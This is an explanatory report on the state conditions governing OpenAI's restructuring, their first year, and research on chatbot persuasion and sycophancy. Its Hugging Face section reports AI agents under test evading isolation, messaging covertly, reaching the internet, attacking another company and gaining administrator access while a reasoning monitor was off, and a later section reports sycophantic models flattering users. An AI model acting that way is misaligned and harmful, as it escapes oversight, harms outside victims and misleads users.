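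Taylor, the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes because of the discussions and was better for them.

### What the California memorandum requires

The table sorts the main commitments by type. It lists advance notice separately from other monitoring because notice comes before a change. The matches to paragraphs in Delaware's statement come from a comparison by Not For Private Gain (2026).

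| Commitment | Type | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both headquarters stay in California | Constraint | 1 | None |
| The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and can remove them | Constraint | 2 | 1 |
| The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation | Constraint | 3 | 2 |
| The PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles | Monitoring | 4 | 3 |
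| The PBC needs the Foundation's written consent for six kinds of change | Constraint | 7 | 5 |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Constraint | 8 | 6 |
| The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays under the Foundation and has an approval right | Constraint | 9 | 7 |
| The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board but may observe its meetings | Constraint | 10 | 8 |
| The SSC can halt a model's release | Constraint | 11 | 9 |
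| The PBC gives the Foundation staff, research and technology without charge | Constraint | 13 | 11 |
| Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Constraint | 14 | 12 |
| Independent directors form a majority of the PBC's board | Constraint | 15 | 13 |
| The PBC publishes a report on its mission every year | Monitoring | 17 | 15 |
| The Foundation meets the attorney general twice a year, and the PBC's senior staff every quarter | Monitoring | 18 | 16 |
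| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | Notice | 19 | 17 |
| The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense | Monitoring | 20 | 18 |
| Directors who serve on both boards take yearly training in their duties | Constraint | 21 | 19 |

Most of the constraints give the final say to the Foundation, not to the state. The PBC needs the Foundation's written consent to amend its governance guidelines, change the article of its charter that states the mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs consent to create most other kinds of share that can vote for directors, or to change its charter in a way that harms the Class N holder in particular. The attorneys general thus left a charity as the gatekeeper of OpenAI's structure and kept their existing power to supervise that charity.

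The mission-only rule goes further than ordinary PBC law. On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all, including revenue lost by delaying a dangerous model. The rule also covers every decision SSC members make in that role. On other matters, such as pricing or lobbying, the usual balancing duty applies. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) criticizes that gap, because lobbying against a safety law could hurt the mission as much as a careless release.

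The SSC can require safeguards for a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, receives all the information that the PBC's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety and security. The Foundation must also tell Bonta's office in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

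The Foundation also has a claim on the PBC's resources. If the two disagree about what staff or technology the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, the Foundation's board decides. That could matter a great deal to a committee of part-time directors who must judge the work of thousands of engineers.

Some of the remaining commitments are weaker than they look. Paragraph 3 fixes the Foundation's mission "as of the Recapitalization", so it does not rule out a later amendment. The memorandum lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's relationships compromise their independence. According to Obsolete, watchdog groups have pointed out that three directors, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could gain from its growth.

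In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that shares its values, and to help it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office calling the Charter one of the key concessions. But the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not include the promise, and the campaign doubts that the promise legally binds the company.

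The monitoring provisions go further than Delaware law, which requires every PBC to give its stockholders a statement every two years. OpenAI must publish its report, and its senior staff must give Bonta's office timely information on operations and progress towards the mission. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish what happens at the meetings, so the public sees only the report.

### How Delaware's list differs

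Jennings stated three aims for her review: to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to treat the nonprofit fairly in money and access to technology. The commitments she obtained are almost the same as Bonta's, and much of the wording matches. Only California obtained the promises about headquarters and charitable assets held in the state, and only Bonta receives notice of a plan to move a headquarters away.

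The documents also differ in form. California's is an agreement that both parties signed, while Delaware's is a statement by the attorney general that depends on commitments from the company. Because the two overlap, OpenAI would still face oversight from one state if a new attorney general in the other lost interest in it. Delaware's nonprofit watchdogs consider their role significant, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025).

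### Where the conditions stop

The 21-day notice gives Bonta no veto. If the Foundation wanted to let another company buy the PBC, it would have to notify his office at least 21 days before consenting and include all the material facts. The 21 days would not start until the notice was complete. His office could ask questions and hire experts. Paragraph 20 mentions the cost of "making the determination", but no paragraph gives him the power to refuse. To stop the sale, he would need to persuade a judge that the Foundation was breaching its duties or the agreement. Three weeks is very little time to prepare such a case, given that Delaware's original review took more than a year.

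Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted. The memorandum sets no fine or other penalty for a breach, so the remedy would depend on the judge. OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, because ending the memorandum requires the written consent of both parties. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without asking a court or the legislature.

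The largest gap is in paragraph 2. The Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board decides when, "if ever", to give them up. The consent rights would end at the same time. Giving up the shares would presumably require notice as a change of control, a term the memorandum does not define. The directors would still owe a duty to the mission, and Bonta could sue if they breached it. But he was in the same position before the memorandum, when a board was preparing to give up control and he had to threaten litigation.

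This gap is wider because many of the promises concern what the PBC will do, but the nonprofit Foundation signed the agreement. As long as the Foundation can replace the PBC's directors, it can make the company keep those promises. If it gave up that power, the attorney general might have a valid agreement that the Foundation could no longer carry out.

Ordinary shareholders also have some power over the board. The memorandum gives the Foundation exclusive power to appoint directors, but not exclusive power to remove them. Under the PBC's certificate, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If every ordinary share has an equal vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal would need support from about 90% of the other shares. That percentage would fall if new share issues diluted the Foundation's stake.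 The Foundation alone would still choose the replacement.

Critics worry more about who sits on the Foundation's board. When the deal closed, every member except Kolter was also a director of the PBC. Someone on both boards might have to decide, on behalf of the charity, whether to remove himself from the PBC's board. Training in fiduciary duties may help an honest director notice this conflict but does not eliminate it. Not For Private Gain points out that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares would chiefly protect them from large investors such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a takeover by Elon Musk.

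Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He can point to November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Public Citizen had earlier asked both attorneys general, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. Weissman's criticism applies more to the people who hold the nonprofit's legal powers than to the powers themselves, which are real. The conditions add only one new outsider, the second director who must serve only on the Foundation's board.

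The scope of the SSC's authority is partly secret. The memorandum refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and a contract between the PBC and the Foundation, neither of which OpenAI has published. Bonta is entitled to the contract, but outsiders cannot tell whether a "safety and security" matter includes, for example, training a model that the company never releases.

### The old, proposed and final structures

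Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with both the 2019 structure and the December 2024 plan. The table condenses its findings.

| Feature | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Appoints and removes directors; approves safety and security decisions |
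| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit's management | None over the business | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | No by default | Yes, through the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus the warrant |

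The campaign calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both judgements can be right. The attorneys general recovered a good deal compared with the December 2024 proposal, but OpenAI still gave up management control by the nonprofit, the caps and the reservation of AGI, all of which were part of its 2019 structure. Lovely thinks the officials should have compared the new structure with the 2019 one, since in his reading the law allowed the change only if it served the mission better than the existing structure. He suspects that politics decided the matter, as both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI's executives had reportedly discussed leaving California. Neither official has published a finding that the new structure serves the mission better than the old one, and the memorandum records only that Bonta will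 not object.

The attorneys general now supervise a nonprofit that makes fewer decisions, so charity law covers less of the business. But the scheduled meetings, yearly report and specific promises give them more to enforce than a general duty did, and they may well be more active than before.

How good the exchange is financially for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI is moderately successful, 26% of the company is worth far more than 2%. If it is extremely successful, the old caps would have sent nearly all further profit to the nonprofit, whereas now about three-quarters goes to others. Lovely illustrates this with assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek under which OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. That valuation is speculative, and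 outsiders cannot calculate how valuable OpenAI would have to become for the old terms to be better for the nonprofit, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the caps in force in 2025 nor the size of the warrant.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could also lead the Foundation, and so the SSC, to favour speed over caution. On its interpretation, the warrant rewards a tenfold gain within 15 years. OpenAI's wording, that the price must have risen tenfold "after 15 years", would give the Foundation less reason to hurry. Under either reading, the Foundation can halt a release and now owns a quarter of the company that would profit from it.

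## What have the OpenAI conditions done in their first year?

OpenAI met the condition with the clearest deadline, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has at least twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The conditions faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The incident involved safety decisions, on which the conditions allow OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, but neither of his two claims is for breach of the conditions.

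### The record so far

The table shows what was publicly known about the main conditions in late November 2026.

| Condition | Public record |
|---|---|
| Both headquarters stay in California | Kept |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In dispute since the Hugging Face incident |
| The SSC can halt a model's release | Two formal requests for delay, at unknown dates |
| The PBC gives the Foundation staff, research and technology | No public sign of staff for the SSC |
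| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Met on 9 September 2026 |
| Independent directors form a majority of the PBC's board | OpenAI has not explained which directors it counts as independent |
| The PBC publishes a yearly report on its mission | No first report appears to be public |
| The Foundation and the PBC's senior staff meet the attorney general | Confidential |

The best evidence about the SSC came from a private lawsuit, Musk's case against OpenAI. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that its questions or requests for data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that had opposed the restructuring, quoted the testimony in a September review of OpenAI's compliance and found it encouraging.

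Kolter was under oath and in a position to know, so his testimony deserves weight. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the restructuring, so one or both requests may predate the conditions. OpenAI also accepted the requests without resisting, so they don't show what would happen if its executives thought a delay too expensive. Anthropic's delay of Mythos is weak evidence about its trustees for the same reason.

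### The second outside director

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain criticized the company in its review for not having named one. On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees.

Campaigners who grade OpenAI on a website called *OpenAI Report Card* concede that the appointment met the condition, but they call it the bare minimum and suspect that the company wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face incident. The motive matters less than how many votes the new director adds. The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the PBC's board. If each director has one vote, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of at least four of those nine to win a decision. They can ask awkward questions and record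 their objections, but they cannot replace a PBC director on their own.

In July, OpenAI added two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is an important OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. Over the first year, the number of outsiders on the Foundation's board thus rose by one and the number of directors on both boards rose by two.

The campaigners also point to business deals that came to light through the Musk trial. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. Only D'Angelo's stake bears on the condition about independent directors, because Altman and Brockman are executives and would not count as independent.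 His stake does not prove a breach, because the PBC's own board decides which directors are independent. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the standard the board uses and the names of the directors who meet it.

### Money without engineers

The memorandum entitles the Foundation to whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs from the PBC. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone whose job was to oversee the PBC. The Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it still had no chief executive.

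Lack of money does not explain this. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by September, on the campaign's figures. In March the Foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion within a year and to recruit an executive director for its grants, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). That is far more than the $7.6 million the nonprofit granted in 2024, but only about half of one per cent of the stake's value. A team of engineers to help the SSC would cost a small fraction of the $1 billion.

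OpenAI may be giving the committee unannounced help, for example by lending it employees. This would satisfy the wording of the condition. However, the employees would be checking the work of colleagues they expected to return to, and the committee would depend on these employees for its understanding of the risks.

### The missing report and the missing word

Campaigners expected the PBC to publish its first annual report on its mission around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring closed. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by late November.

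Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain in the report what counts as a "safety and security" matter, how the SSC had used its powers, and whether the committee had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. It also asked how OpenAI would carry out its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. A report could satisfy the condition without answering any of these questions, because the PBC's board has wide discretion over what to include.

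The dispute over OpenAI's mission wording is mostly about a tax form. A scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed that OpenAI's 2024 filing, released in November 2025, dropped the word "safely" from its mission. The previous year's version described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. The scholar considered the deletion a significant shift, and *OpenAI Report Card* counts it against the company's record on safety.

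The deletion probably breaks no condition, because the tax form does not alter the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the OpenAI Foundation still states in the same words. An unsafe product would be hard to reconcile with that mission anyway. The change still has a drawback, because employees and journalists quote a short public statement when they accuse a company of straying, and the new one mentions neither safety nor financial pressure.

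### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in what it believed were sealed environments. The models ran as agents, programs that can take long sequences of actions on their own. From 12 May 2026, some agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised internal board. A team at OpenAI noticed this but did not understand its significance, according to Not For Private Gain, which reconstructed the sequence from the company's disclosures and other public reports.

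Two more warnings followed. On 27 June OpenAI's incident responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repair erased the message board, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July.

The agents soon found another way to communicate and to reach the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. It announced the finding on 21 July.

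OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its main safeguards, software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, was not running during these evaluations. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to outside systems in 2026. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious of these in scale and sophistication.

### What the committee could have known

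Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the message board, the June warning or the July crash before the attack. OpenAI has since said the committee is overseeing its investigation, which is a proper use of it but comes after the harm.

The conditions gave the committee a weak means of finding out sooner, because Kolter is entitled only to information that reaches the PBC's directors. The early signs seem to have stayed with the engineers and incident responders, and if the directors never heard of them, Kolter had no right to be told. A committee with its own technical staff might have picked up a report that someone had classified as minor, so the campaigners' complaint about staffing is substantive.

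The committee's legal authority over the tests is also uncertain. Its best-known power is to stop a release, and OpenAI had not released these models. Delaware's statement, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, gives the committee a wider role in overseeing safety processes for "model development and deployment". The committee also has an approval right over the PBC's safety and security actions. Restarting a hacking evaluation three days after agents had crashed a server sounds like such an action, but the contract that defines the approval right is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI needed the committee's consent.

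### What the mission-only rule required

Not For Private Gain argues that before the attack, OpenAI's employees made safety and security decisions about how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to watch it, and how quickly to resume. The campaign asks whether the mission alone could have justified those decisions.

The mission-only rule is hard to apply to these facts for two reasons. First, it binds directors and SSC members, but engineers and managers seem to have made the known decisions. A director could still be at fault for failing to set up a system to report such problems, but proving that would require evidence of what the board did and knew. Second, the rule governs directors' reasons and does not set a standard of care. A director would have broken it by letting the tests continue to protect a launch date, even if no agent had escaped, but not by allowing them in the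 sincere but badly mistaken belief that fast testing served humanity.

OpenAI's conduct after the incident is mixed evidence. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, appeared to be approaching the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical, and OpenAI paused some work on it. On 18 August it promised new safeguards and took steps to slow training. Those choices cost money and delayed its work. But OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, 38 days after announcing that its models had carried out the attack.

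Not For Private Gain also found that the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe, was 17 months old and did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. OpenAI had committed to reviewing the policy at least once a year. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reported that the company rewrote its safety framework after the breach. OpenAI had not already updated it to reflect the conditions, which suggests that the restructuring had changed the company's legal documents faster than its daily procedures.

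### Subpoenas from three states

States that had no agreement with OpenAI moved at least as quickly as the two that did. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to Altman about the incident. Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed documents from OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation as well as the business, and asked for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns.

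Rob Bonta announced California's investigation at the beginning of September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), in which the trade newsletter Shopifreaks summarized a Politico report. The regular meetings under the memorandum may have given him early access that Alabama lacked, but they are confidential, so nobody outside can confirm it.

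At the end of September, Bonta served his own subpoena, which he described in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He spoke of developers' "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks and did not mention the memorandum. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to giving his office information. It said it had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organizations and published its findings.

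In Delaware, Kathy Jennings served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after the hack (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2 November). It is unclear whether she relied on the commitments in her Statement of No Objection or on the general powers of her office. Either way, Delaware chose to use compulsion even though it was already entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI.

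### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lapses in control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

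The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. Both laws apply to any company that does business in the state, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against a developer that had never been a nonprofit.

Bonta had practical reasons to prefer general law. The memorandum contains no penalties, while the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of the 80 episodes once, the maximum would be only $200,000 per defendant, but counting each person misled could make it far higher. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. General law applies directly to the PBC, whereas it was the Foundation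 that signed the memorandum. To prove a nuisance, he does not have to show what any director was thinking, which he would have to do under the mission-only rule.

One of his accusations does overlap with the conditions. He says that OpenAI thwarted his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The memorandum requires the PBC's senior staff to give his office timely information about operations. If his account is right, either this regular reporting failed or his office did not think it covered such incidents. He could ask the same San Francisco court to enforce that requirement.

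OpenAI denies that it is secretive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. His point about other laboratories is a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's assurances to the public were misleading. No court has ruled on the allegations.

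On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI also announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This could supply some of the expertise that the SSC seems to lack, if the findings reach the committee. But no condition requires OpenAI to continue this voluntary programme.

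The conditions made the Foundation responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety decisions, but Bonta's suit now accuses both the Foundation and the business it is supposed to control of endangering the public. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable funds.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share sale in early June 2026. Within days, 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Not For Private Gain cites reports that the listing could come in 2027 or sooner. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing.

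A stock market listing would not end the conditions. As long as the Foundation kept its Class N shares, it could still appoint directors, however many ordinary shares the PBC sold. If OpenAI wanted to copy Anthropic and give its founders a special share that voted for directors, it would ordinarily need the Foundation's written consent. Anthropic's founders did not need consent from any such body. But nine of the eleven people who would decide whether to give that consent are also directors of the company asking for it.

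New shares would slightly weaken the Foundation's protection against other shareholders removing its directors. If the Foundation still held 26% and OpenAI then sold new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's stake would fall to 23.4%. A two-thirds vote to remove a director against its wishes would still need about 87% of the other shares, down from 90%.

The condition that independent directors form a majority of the PBC's board would become more useful if OpenAI went public. OpenAI would probably be exempt from the stock exchange's own version of this rule as a "controlled company", but the condition would still apply.

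After a listing, the daily share price would also reflect investors' reactions to the SSC's decisions. If the committee halted an important model, the shares might fall within hours, and the Foundation, one of the largest shareholders, would lose billions of dollars on paper. The mission-only rule requires directors to disregard that loss, but employees who hold shares and investors who bought at the higher price have no such duty and could complain.

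Going public would nevertheless reveal parts of the structure that the conditions left undisclosed. Companies that sell shares to the public must generally file their material contracts with the SEC, though they may redact some terms. If OpenAI's lawyers considered the agreement between the Foundation and the PBC material, outsiders could read what the SSC has the right to approve. OpenAI might also have to tell investors when the committee stopped a major release, whereas the public learned of the two earlier requests only because Musk's lawsuit went to trial.

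## How far do AI companies shape public culture and users' thinking?

The mission-only rule in the OpenAI conditions may well not cover what ChatGPT tells people about politics or how readily it agrees with them. Yet this everyday influence is a common reason for treating AI developers differently from other companies. Researchers have measured parts of it, mostly in short experiments.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

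ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The service had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025. Anthropic counted about 40 million customers when it went public, although customers and weekly users are different measures.

In *How people use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that nearly three-quarters of messages on consumer plans were unrelated to work by mid-2025. Practical guidance, looking up information and writing made up almost 80% of conversations. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, but users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so about 340 million a week were on those subjects.

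Political use is less common but not rare. Luettgau and colleagues estimated in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026) that 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

Since September 2026, OpenAI has also given ChatGPT a more active role by offering "dots", agents that watch a user's email and calendar and point out things the user may have missed. These agents affect what people notice, as well as what they read when they ask a question. The experiments below tested conversations and writing suggestions, not agents like these.

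### Persuasion in conversation

The most demanding test of AI persuasion came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something neutral. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them chose the issues. The AI models moved opinions about 13 points more than the neutral chat did.

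| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and pace, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims.

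In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence over the neutral chat, compared with 7 pence for a professional fundraiser. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults by some of the same researchers, likewise found sizable effects on behaviour such as signing a real petition.

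These effects faded considerably. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked the participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

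In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants' views shifted by an average of 9.4 points. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, one of the models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Views of well-known candidates seem harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a conversation of about six minutes shifted support by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. This effect was larger than that of a typical video advertisement, and about a third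 of it lasted over a month. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that real campaigns might produce different results.

In all these experiments the researchers told the model to persuade, which a company does not normally do with its public chatbot. *Hidden persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary use. In that study, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with Claude 3, GPT-4 or Llama 3, and the researchers did not tell the models to favour either side. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. This is better evidence about companies' influence than the larger studies, because any slant came from the models as their developers built them. But it is one modest experiment with models that are now old.

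### Help with writing

People may be less alert to persuasion when they ask for help with a text than when they are having an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one answer. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts, and a survey afterwards showed that the writers' own opinions had shifted too.

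Members of the same team later tested automatic suggestions on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, covered 2,582 people in two experiments. Those who saw biased suggestions moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is an eighth of the scale, roughly what the most persuasive models achieved in open debate. People's opinions moved even when they rejected the suggested text, and warning them about possible bias made little difference.

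*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write alone search their memories for ideas, whereas people who write with an assistant spend more of their effort judging and extending the ideas it suggests. The assistant therefore largely determines which ideas they consider.

Writing assistants also affect style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States completed writing tasks about everyday culture. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. The sample is small, but no single user could notice this effect, since each person sees only their own text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI help also systematically changes how other people perceive writers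 and their views.

### Words that spread from chatbots into speech

The best evidence of cultural influence outside the laboratory concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, notably "delve", far more than people did. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes, screened to remove scripted speech. For each word, they built a comparison from other words that ChatGPT did not overuse and whose popularity had changed in the same way before its release.

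In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than the comparison predicted 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, although the increase was statistically credible for only 13. The effect was weaker elsewhere, and in sports podcasts "delve" became slightly less common.

An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots caused the change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use particular synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". Later, when they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% of participants noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

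Use of "delve" in science podcasts later fell, and by early 2026 it was below the level the comparison predicted. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and that OpenAI also made later models use it less. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", remained popular. Changing people's word choice is a mild form of influence. The researchers suspect that habits of thought could spread in the same way, but they did not test this.

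### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with its user or flattering them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants on conflicts between people, including real ones from the participants' own lives. Those who received sycophantic advice were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

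The same participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trains its models to please users may therefore make them more sycophantic without intending to. The experiments measured intentions straight after a conversation, so they do not show whether people went on to treat their friends or partners worse.

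### How a company sets a model's behaviour

Developers train a model to predict text, then adjust it in a stage called post-training. People or other AI models grade its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. Whoever chooses the grading rules strongly influences how the model responds to a political question or a user's bad idea.

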